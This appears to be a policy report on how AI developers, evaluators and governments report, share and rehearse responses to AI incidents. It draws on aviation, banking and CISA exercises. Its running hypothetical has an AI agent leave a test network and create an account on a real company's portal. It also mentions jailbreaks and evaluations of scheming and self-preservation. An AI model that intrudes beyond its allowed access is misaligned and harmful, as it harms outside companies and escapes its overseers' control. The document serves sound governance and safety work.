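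For the driver, the dates range from day 7 to day 25. The later dates assume that the developer discovered the incident, or its model's involvement, only when it confirmed the connection. The thresholds also conflict, because a broken finger is a bodily injury that could count under the American laws but may not be "serious" harm under the European code. Neither American law defines "loss of control", so one lawyer could argue that the evaluator lost control when the agent left the mock network, and another that it kept control because the agent did what it was told on a machine the evaluator could switch off at any moment.

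If the software company instead sold the same agent for a purpose that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as evaluating people's creditworthiness, Article 73 would require that company, as the provider, to report serious incidents to a national authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as an early warning system for harmful patterns. The developer would still report to the AI Office under the code, so two companies would describe the same event to two authorities, possibly using different names for it.

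The parties can avoid most of these conflicts if they all start one clock at reasonable suspicion and write one report by the strictest deadline. The first version can be short, because both American laws let developers amend their reports. Some early reports may prove wrong, so the form should clearly separate observations from guesses.

Both states also let their offices accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own. That would save companies from reporting twice. But the federal rule would not have to require any report to the state, so California could lose the early information it passed the law to get.

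None of these reports to governments reaches the freight company. The two American laws also don't require the evaluator to report. Both laws let the evaluator submit a report as a member of the public, but the office can choose whether to read it.

### Who should receive which details

A single report for every recipient would tell some people too much and others too little. The freight company needs the name of the second account, the times of the logins, the network addresses they came from and a list of the records the agent opened. It does not need the instructions the software company gave its agent. The developer needs the full transcript and the exact version of the model so it can look for the same behaviour among other customers. Other evaluators need only a description of the mistake and a way to check their own files, and it hardly matters to them whose portal it was. The public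 can wait for a short statement of what happened and whether it is over.

The most developed procedure for sharing technical details of attacks is the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in January 2025 after exercises with AI companies. It belongs to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which CISA works with companies and foreign partners. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the playbook guides AI providers, developers and adopters on sharing information voluntarily, and identifies kinds of information that other operators of critical infrastructure could use.

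In outline, a partner that finds an incident or a vulnerability collects details others could act on, such as how it noticed the problem, which systems are affected and what traces the intruder left. It marks how widely the information may be shared and sends it to CISA. CISA checks the report, compares it with other information it has and passes on what other partners need to defend themselves. CISA says the playbook also explains what protections apply to shared information and what the agency does when it receives it, so a company can find out beforehand what will happen to its report.

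The markings come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which many security teams use. Red information is only for the individuals who receive it. Recipients can share amber information with colleagues and clients who need it, green information with the wider security community, and clear information with anyone. The evaluator could send the name of the second account to the freight company's security manager as red, and the warning about test files to other evaluators as green.

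The playbook is voluntary. It deals with cybersecurity, so it offers little guidance if a model gives dangerous advice on biology without a security breach. CISA asks partners to build the playbook into their own procedures and suggest improvements, but a company that hasn't done so before an incident probably won't start reading it during one.

State offices share their reports less widely, and both laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. California's officials may pass reports to other parts of government after weighing trade secrets and security, and New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general. Everyone else has to wait for an annual summary without names, due from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. An evaluator with the same wrong address in its files might therefore hear of the mistake a year later, if at all. The secrecy makes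 developers more willing to be frank, but it means companies need a faster channel of their own.

### Evidence, containment and closure

The contract annex protects the logs, but not everything else on the cloud machine. If the woman at the evaluator switches the machine off, she stops the agent but erases the machine's working memory, which may include the password the agent used. Suspending the machine and cutting its network connection stops the agent just as quickly and keeps the memory intact. An engineer can then copy the memory and disk and calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. She will not work this out on a Friday night, so the playbook should name the exact command.

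Some organisations hold other evidence without knowing it. The developer may delete its records of API requests after a few weeks, or replace the model with a new version so that nobody can repeat the test. The freight company's portal may overwrite its login history. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission wants providers to record relevant information continuously because the signs that led up to a serious incident have often been scattered or lost by the time a provider recognises it. A request to preserve records should therefore go out with the first warning, before anyone has decided how serious the event is.

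Updating incident reports keeps early mistakes from becoming the official account. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that signatories of the European code must update their reports regularly and keep them. The code requires signatories to update a report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution, and store reports for at least five years. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission has also issued a form with a field for each item the code requires.

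Four weeks is far too long for the freight company, which will want news on Saturday morning. Agreeing on a time for the next message helps even if there is nothing new to report, because people who expect a call at nine do not keep calling before then.

Somebody must also have the authority to close the case. If the evaluator decides alone, it may close the case once its own machines are clean, even though the second account still exists. It is better to keep the case open until the freight company confirms the account's removal, the parties know how the wrong address got into the files, and a named person has promised to correct the other copies.

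### Writing a procedure by consensus

No existing document combines these steps for developers, deployers, evaluators and the people they might harm. Simon (2026), who works at Microsoft Security, argued in September in *The Crowd in the Machine* that these groups should write one together. He notes that OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing incidents after acknowledging that no common standard existed. He proposes instead a joint procedure with a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of evidence and fixed terms on which independent investigators can see it.

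His model is work he did with Israeli and Jordanian emergency services, which might have to respond to the same earthquake. In *Cross-border emergency coordination and communications using social media*, Simon, Aharonson-Daniel and colleagues (2015) describe writing a joint procedure for using social media after such a disaster. They reviewed the literature and drew up six categories of content, divided into 30 sub-categories. They then put these to 28 experts in two rounds of a modified Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals separately, learn how the group answered and rate them again. A proposal needed at least 75% agreement to pass, and all six categories and 26 of the sub-categories did. The team turned those that passed into flow diagrams, which it took to a joint forum for approval.

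Teams from both countries also tried the approach with 22 mock casualties hidden around a university campus. A mixed team of eight that used social media found 21 of them, and a mixed team of eight that relied on conventional methods found 19. The difference is small, and the exercise compared ways of communicating, so it did not test whether a procedure written by consensus works better than one written by a single authority.

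The method is still attractive for AI because it does not need an authority over all the participants. People who helped to write a procedure also know that it exists, and rating proposals separately keeps the largest company from dominating the discussion. But with 28 experts and a 75% threshold, 21 must agree, so any eight can block a proposal. If eight panel members came from developers, they could block every rule about handing over logs while letting minor ones pass. The panel's membership therefore matters more than the technique, and it should include people who could speak for a company like the freight firm.

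Rescuers on both sides of a border all want to find survivors, but a developer and someone harmed by its AI agent may end up as opponents in court. An expert's vote also does not commit the employer who will have to pay. The panel could reduce these problems by publishing rejected proposals, with each group's votes, so that legislators can see where voluntary agreement failed.

Governments can use a similar approach for rules they are not yet ready to adopt. Chatham House recommends that negotiators draft "off-the-shelf" agreements in calm conditions, settling their scope, language and main obligations. It cites a draft agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, that was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Chatham House also recommends making these texts modular, so that officials can choose the parts that suit a particular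 crisis. It acknowledges that governments will use them only if they have the political will at the time.

### Plans that exist only on paper

A careful procedure may do nothing except reassure people. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called some disaster plans "fantasy documents" after studying plans for large oil spills, nuclear war and an accident at the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island. Organisations had little or no experience of such events, so they based their confidence on familiar events that were only superficially similar. The plans persuaded regulators and the public that somebody was in control, which Clarke thought was often their main function.

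At Shoreham, the county refused to help plan an evacuation because it did not believe one could succeed. The electricity company wrote a plan anyway and assigned its own employees to direct traffic. An AI developer could easily do the same by writing a playbook that assigns large roles to a cloud provider and a national security agency that neither has accepted.

Eleven years after Clarke's book, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. BP had a regional spill plan of nearly 600 pages, which the US government had approved. The plan included walruses among the wildlife to protect, though none live in the Gulf, and gave the contact details of a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. A congressional hearing in June 2010 revealed that other large oil companies had almost identical plans prepared by the same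 contractor, and that several of those also mentioned walruses.

The claims about capacity did more damage than those embarrassing errors. BP had planned for a leak of up to 250,000 barrels a day and stated that its equipment could recover nearly twice that amount. The actual flow was about 60,000 barrels a day, a quarter of the planned worst case, yet skimming vessels recovered only about 3% of the oil. Nobody could have foreseen this shortfall from the plan, because its recovery figure was the sum of what the equipment could collect in theory. The plan also contained little on how to close a damaged well a mile under water, so engineers had to devise methods while the oil was flowing.

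Clarke's argument is a serious objection to AI playbooks, because loss of control over a powerful model is the kind of event nobody has handled. It applies less to an unexplained login, since several companies have dealt with intrusions by AI agents and ordinary security teams deal with unfamiliar accounts every week. A playbook can be detailed where such experience exists. Elsewhere, its writers should admit that they don't know what would work and cover only contacts, powers and evidence.

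A few checks can distinguish a usable plan from a fantasy document before a disaster. Everyone named in the plan should have agreed to their task. For every capability, such as revoking a key within 15 minutes, the plan should give the date someone last did it and how long it took. An employee on her second night shift should be able to understand the first page. The plan should also specify when it no longer applies. BP's plan, for example, could have specified that it didn't cover wells too deep for a diver.

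Keeping the plan current takes regular work. Suppose it names seven people, each with a 20% chance of changing jobs in a year. After twelve months without an update, the chance that all seven entries are still right is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. If somebody calls every number once a quarter and corrects the list, the chance never falls below about 68%. Somebody checking BP's list this way would have found out about the wildlife expert with one call.

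## Passing warnings and test results between organisations

A playbook helps the organisation that keeps it. But another evaluator may have copied the same test files, including the wrong address, and nobody there will look for the error unless someone tells them about it.

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

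### What is worth passing on, and why people keep it back

Near misses are worth sharing because a rare error looks like bad luck to an organisation that has seen it only once. Suppose ten evaluators use similar files, and each has a 5% chance a year of losing an agent through a wrong address. An evaluator relying only on its own experience would wait an average of 20 years for its first case. If all ten shared their cases, the group would have a 40% chance of hearing about one in any year, and the average wait for the first would be about two and a half years.

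A vulnerability in one company's model matters to other companies because the same jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards, may work on their models too. Test results can also be useful to competitors. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), a developer might revise its safety policy after learning of another's new capabilities or risks. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. A developer should therefore share the model version, the tools the model had and any safeguards that were switched off, along with the score.

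Everyone who holds such information has some reason to keep quiet. The evaluator would have to admit a careless mistake to its competitors and might lose its client to one of them. The developer worries that a rival will learn how it trains its models, and the software company may lose customers who hear about the stray login. A government institute often needs the developer's permission to test its models, so it has to be discreet. Some of this reluctance is justified, because an attacker could learn how to use a jailbreak from a full description of it.

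*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Confidential reports in aviation

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme to collect reports of unsafe events. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, the space agency, receive the reports instead. NASA has no power to punish pilots. This arrangement is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

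Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report to NASA, whose analysts read each report, remove the names and return a dated slip as proof of filing. If the FAA learns of a reported violation from another source, it can still record the violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA had not found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

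NASA alerts manufacturers, airports or the FAA to urgent hazards, and publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database. It has received more than two million reports, including roughly 100,000 a year recently. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use the reports to calculate how often a given error happens. It is also hard to separate the reporting system's effect from everything else that has made flying safer.

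The AI industry could borrow aviation's use of a neutral organisation to read reports and its limited immunity for those who file them. Removing names would help much less than it does in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have written a given report, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and a report about a thousand agents attacking a website would immediately identify the developer. AI companies would therefore have to rely more on legal protection than on anonymity.

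### Banks that warn each other

An information-sharing centre passes warnings among companies in one industry. The best-known is FS-ISAC, which American financial firms founded in 1999 after a presidential directive encouraged such centres. Firms pay to belong. When a bank's security staff notice a fraudulent email or a hostile network address, they send the details to the centre, anonymously if they prefer. Other members can then block the address before the attacker reaches them.

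The membership rules, the Traffic Light markings and American law on sharing cyber threats give contributors some protection. In return for contributing, they receive everyone else's warnings. FS-ISAC says its members operate in about 75 countries and hold some $100 trillion in assets, but there is little public evidence of how many attacks it has prevented.

A centre like this needs regular contributors. CISA runs an automated system that companies and agencies use to exchange technical signs of attacks. In 2024 government inspectors reported that the number of signs shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large contributor had stopped sharing. Sharing through an AI centre with only six members could fall just as sharply if one left.

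### Telling the maker first

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows a fixed time to fix it before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, normally allows 90 days. In 2022 it said that makers had fixed 351 (about 93%) of the 376 flaws it reported under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. Makers took an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. The deadline probably helped, though makers may have become faster for other reasons too.

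The researcher gets public credit and sometimes a payment. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people under the federal hacking law for good-faith security research. If a flaw affects many makers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can tell all of them before anyone publishes it.

This procedure works reasonably well for jailbreaks, although a developer may not be able to fix one as completely as it can fix an ordinary software flaw. It works badly for the wrong address, because any evaluator can correct its own copy in a minute and a 90-day wait would only leave the error in use. A quick warning to everyone, like those banks send each other, would work better.

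### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acts as a small information-sharing centre for AI companies. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Recipients may use this information only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or incident plans.

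A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used the agreement to develop test data on biological and cyber risks. The Forum gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much members exchanged. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, says that the full agreement is not public, which makes it impossible to check whether or how the Forum enforces it.

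The Forum would probably not hear about the mistake in the test files, because the evaluator is not a member and a wrong address is a flaw in a test rather than a model. The developer could perhaps report the agent's behaviour under "model autonomy", one of the Forum's examples of a worrying capability, but that would not prompt other evaluators to check their own test files. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. Sharing with evaluators would be at least as useful, because they see the details of tests at several developers.

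The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes between continuous sharing among trusted parties, formal reporting to an authority, and containing an incident. The Forum thinks near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, and that sharing something voluntarily should not trigger a duty to report it, because companies would then share less.

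Separating sharing from reporting is reasonable for minor events, but it could let a company discuss a serious incident privately with competitors instead of reporting it. Aviation handles this better because pilots get no immunity for accidents or crimes, even if they promptly write to NASA about them. An AI agreement could similarly protect sharing without changing any legal duty to report.

### Testing somebody else's model

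In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) explains that each company used its own in-house tests. Anthropic's tests covered, among other things, flattery of users, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests. The companies gave each other access with some safeguards relaxed and published their results on the same day in August.

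Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more worrying, especially on misuse. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that OpenAI found Anthropic's Claude 4 models good at respecting the order of priority among instructions but less good at resisting jailbreaks. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that in tests of factual accuracy, some Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions when unsure, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors.

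Anthropic published a result that favoured a competitor, which makes the exercise more credible. The exercise had limited practical value, though, because the models were already in use and both companies had released newer ones by the time the results appeared. Some safeguards were relaxed for the tests, so the results also did not show what an ordinary user could make the models do. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes. A future agreement should keep access for safety tests separate from any commercial dispute.

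Government institutes can test models from competing companies without being competitors themselves. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. The same year, institutes from several countries tested one of Meta's Llama models together and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two institutes may therefore disagree about a model even if both tested it properly, so they should exchange methods along with scores.

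Reporting flaws to the developer has worked at least once. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Early access to the product had helped CAISI's staff understand its design.

In a later case, British testers found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work and told OpenAI, but they could not properly test the final fix, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI says its own tests confirmed that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks the company had verified. AI testers need the developer to grant access again before they can check a fix, whereas a researcher who reports an ordinary software flaw can usually install the new version and check it. The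 original agreement should therefore include a second test.

### What became of the September pledges

Outside evaluators usually see a finished model for a short time. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. These evaluators could notice a dangerous test while it was running, and might hear about alerts like the one OpenAI's staff dismissed in June.

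Negotiating the terms of independent reviews proved harder than promising them. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but not to approve the full text of reports.

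Anthropic announced the most generous arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators start with less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

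On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise.

| Developer and evaluator | Subject | Main limit or concern |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
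| Anthropic and SecureBio | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Model tests, including adversarial ones | Anthropic pays, and Faculty's parent company is a business partner |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may freely interview |
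| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo's terms require it to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a concealed incident would probably not want the company in the conversation. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently,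 which reduces the risk of publishing gossip. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

None of the four evaluators has access to OpenAI's internal messaging system, where they could have seen staff discussing the agents' message board. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to work more closely with the evaluators. It also lets them ask to speak to additional staff.

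Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Even if OpenAI's account is right, its remaining staff need a written rule on what they may tell an evaluator.

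These agreements help more with public reporting than with urgent warnings. An embedded evaluator who sees an agent inside a third party's network cannot wait four months to publish, and needs the same right to warn the network's owner as the evaluator in the contract annex has.

### Whether evaluators can afford to be candid

An evaluator depends on the developer for access even if it takes no fee. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR and Redwood later said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted and edited their Hugging Face report. They stood by its findings, but readers cannot know what a less dependent investigator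 would have written.

Evaluators' financial ties to developers create further difficulties. Anthropic pays Accenture, which owns Faculty, for the embedded work, and Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The letter also asks for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. If all developers paid into a common fund for evaluations, an evaluator's next contract would depend less on a favourable report, though developers could still refuse access.

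Some secrecy is compatible with useful criticism. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that METR had earlier received five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of a risk report, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on this private evidence, so that readers know where they still have to trust it.

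### When several developers hire the same evaluator

Only a small number of organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, according to Frontier Model Forum (2025), and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator shared by two developers can recognise that they have the same problem, even if neither would tell the other. But it can also pass a trade secret from one to the other, or falsely reassure both by applying the same faulty test.

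Sharing an evaluator makes it more likely that several developers will have their secrets stolen at once. Suppose four developers each have their own evaluator, and each evaluator has an independent 5% chance a year of losing its client's secrets to a hacker. The chance that all four developers lose their secrets in the same year is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If they all use one evaluator with the same 5% risk, and a single break-in exposes everything, the chance is one in 20. The expected number of developers affected is 0.2 a year in both cases.

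The companies have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. This would protect secrets, but there are so few qualified evaluators that some developers could be left without one. Nobody would be in a position to spot a flaw that several developers share, either. Using separate teams and computers for each client would have fewer drawbacks. Contracts should also let the evaluator warn all its clients about faults in its own tests, provided it does not reveal where it found them.

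### Whether safety work needs an antitrust waiver

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. In September Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, was suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

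Much of this disagreement can be resolved by asking what the companies want to discuss. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, their statement is a useful model for sharing threats and vulnerabilities, but probably does not settle whether companies can make agreements on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. A warning about a wrong address or a new jailbreak should therefore need no waiver. An agreement to slow down together is much riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could see it as competitors restricting output. Existing law on joint research gives such agreements only partial protection.

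If OpenAI tells its competitors that an unreleased model can plan a cyber attack, they can prepare their defences, but they also learn how far OpenAI has got. OpenAI can reduce the risk by describing the danger without revealing the release date or training method, and by letting each recipient decide alone how to respond.

Smaller companies have a separate objection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Sharing warnings only among members does give those members an advantage. Offering urgent safety warnings to any competent developer or evaluator that accepts the confidentiality rules would answer part of this complaint and make the warnings more useful.

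The US government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Companies can instead ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Lawmakers had reportedly added it to the annual defence bill by September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. An exemption limited to these subjects would reassure cautious lawyers without allowing companies to agree on prices or release dates.

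### Warnings that become evidence

An antitrust exemption would not stop a victim or a prosecutor from using a company's warning against it. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that writing less down is safer.

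A law could prevent regulators and claimants from using a voluntary near-miss report against whoever sent it, but they could still obtain the original logs and question witnesses. The sender would then be no worse off for sharing the report, and a company could not hide evidence by putting it in one. As in aviation, the protection should not cover deliberate wrongdoing or serious harm.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats according to its rules. It also keeps trade secrets protected and limits how regulators can use the information. But it may not cover a jailbreak that yields biological advice, or an agent's odd behaviour in a test. The protection also may not last, since Congress let the Act lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 before reviving it.

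American trade-secret law also protects people who confidentially tell the government about a suspected crime. It would not clearly protect the woman at the evaluator if she gave the freight company details of her client's product, so the contract annex has to permit this disclosure. A warning to other evaluators about the test files need not reveal any trade secret, so the obstacle there is mostly her employer's embarrassment.

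## Rehearsing together: how joint exercises work and what they achieve

The contract annex allows the woman at the evaluator to call the freight company on Friday night, but the night manager may not believe her. She is a stranger calling at eleven to say that a computer program has broken in and somebody must delete an account at once, which sounds very much like fraud. People drafting a contract are unlikely to think of this, but they would probably discover it in the first hour of a rehearsal.

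### How an exercise is built

Organisers start with an objective that the players could fail to meet. "Improve coordination" is too vague. "The freight company hears of the intrusion within 30 minutes, from someone it has reason to trust" is better, because an observer can check it. The objective also determines who has to attend.

The organisers then write a scenario, usually by working backwards from the decisions they want to test. They divide it into "injects", pieces of new information that players receive at set times, such as a customer's complaint or news that an engineer is ill. Each organisation should receive only what it would know in a real incident. If everybody reads the same briefing, the developer learns at once that the portal is real and doesn't have to find out, which is the hardest part of the evening.

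Controllers give players scripted new information ("injects"), keep time and play the roles of absent parties, such as a journalist or a regulator. Observers record what the players decide, when they decide it and what they knew at the time. The debrief follows immediately, before people begin to remember their decisions as better than they were.

The written findings come a few weeks later. Under the US government's standard guidance, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, the findings are paired with an improvement plan that gives each fix an owner and a deadline. Somebody then has to track the fixes and test them in a later exercise.

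### From conversation to full rehearsal

In a tabletop exercise, the players only talk through what they would do. This is cheap and good at exposing gaps in authority or knowledge, but it cannot show that the planned actions would work. For example, the developer's engineer may say she would revoke the key within 15 minutes, without anyone discovering that her administrator password has expired.

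A functional exercise would catch that, because staff work from their normal desks and use their real telephones and systems while the controllers simulate outside events. For the stray login, the evaluator would ring the developer's emergency number late one evening and ask the engineer to revoke a key created for the exercise.

In a full-scale exercise, organisations also send out the people and equipment they would use in a real emergency. Fire services do this with vehicles and volunteers acting as casualties. An AI equivalent might release an agent into a copy of the freight company's portal, with the company's consent, and have all the parties find it, stop it and preserve the evidence. This is the most realistic rehearsal but also the most expensive, and a setup mistake could cause a real intrusion. It makes sense to hold a tabletop exercise first and correct the obvious faults it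 reveals.

Joint evaluations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, examine how models behave rather than how people respond, so they are not rehearsals in this sense.

### A three-hour tabletop for the stray login

The parties could rehearse the invented incident in one afternoon. The players would be the evaluator's night-shift employee and incident lead, the developer's on-call engineer and head of safety, the software company's duty manager and head of operations, and someone from the cloud provider's emergency desk. A manager from a real freight firm should play the victim, because a colleague of the evaluator's would be too helpful.

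| Exercise time | Story time and new information | Decision that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:15 | Briefing on the rules and roles | None |
| 0:15–0:40 | Friday, 10:40 pm: an unfamiliar host name appears in the transcript, which only the evaluator can see | Will a junior employee stop the run without asking anyone? |
| 0:40–1:05 | 10:50 pm: the host is a real company's portal and the agent has created an account there; the developer's on-call engineer does not answer | Who suspends the key, and who calls the victim? |
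| 1:05–1:35 | 11:10 pm: the night manager suspects a fraud and asks for proof | What may the caller reveal about a client's product? |
| 1:35–1:45 | Break | None |
| 1:45–2:10 | Saturday, 9 am: another customer of the software company reports a strange login by the same agent | Should the software company switch the agent off for everyone, and should the developer pause the model? |
| 2:10–2:30 | Monday: a journalist has most of the story, and the freight company wants more time for repairs | Who speaks, and how long does everyone else wait? |
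| 2:30–3:00 | Debrief | Which repairs come first, and who will make them? |

The third stage has no perfect answer. The caller could tell the manager to look up the evaluator's main number and ring back, which works only if somebody answers that number at night. She could also give the exact time the new account appeared, which the manager can check in the company's own records. Whatever the players choose should go into the prepared script.

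The Saturday inject tests whether participants can change their minds. By then they will have treated the incident as one wrong address in one test. A second login suggests that the agent itself may be at fault, and the people who announced on Friday that the incident was under control now have to say that it may not be.

Players will be tempted to argue that the scenario is unrealistic. This is often a way to avoid an uncomfortable decision, so the controllers should note the objection and carry on unless part of the scenario is technically impossible.

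### CISA's two exercises of 2024

In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran the federal government's first exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, to work through an attack involving an AI-enabled system. According to CISA, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Palantir and several security firms took part, along with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the departments of defence and justice.

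CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, although it later posted one for the first exercise online. In *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, Clayton Romans, an official at the collaborative that led the exercise, told Axios that the exercise had helped CISA learn whom to contact at companies in an AI incident, and helped the companies find their contacts in government. That is a modest result for an afternoon's work by 50 specialists, but a useful one, given how long OpenAI and Services Australia took to find the right people in 2026. However, attending the Virginia exercise did not give OpenAI a contact in the Australian government.

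The second exercise, later in 2024, brought in critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their systems. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the participants tested a draft of the collaboration playbook that the agency published the following January. This was a sensible use of a tabletop exercise, because CISA could still change the text. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, by CISA's count. The agency has described what it wanted to learn from them, but not how quickly or how well the participants responded, so outsiders cannot compare the two groups' performance.

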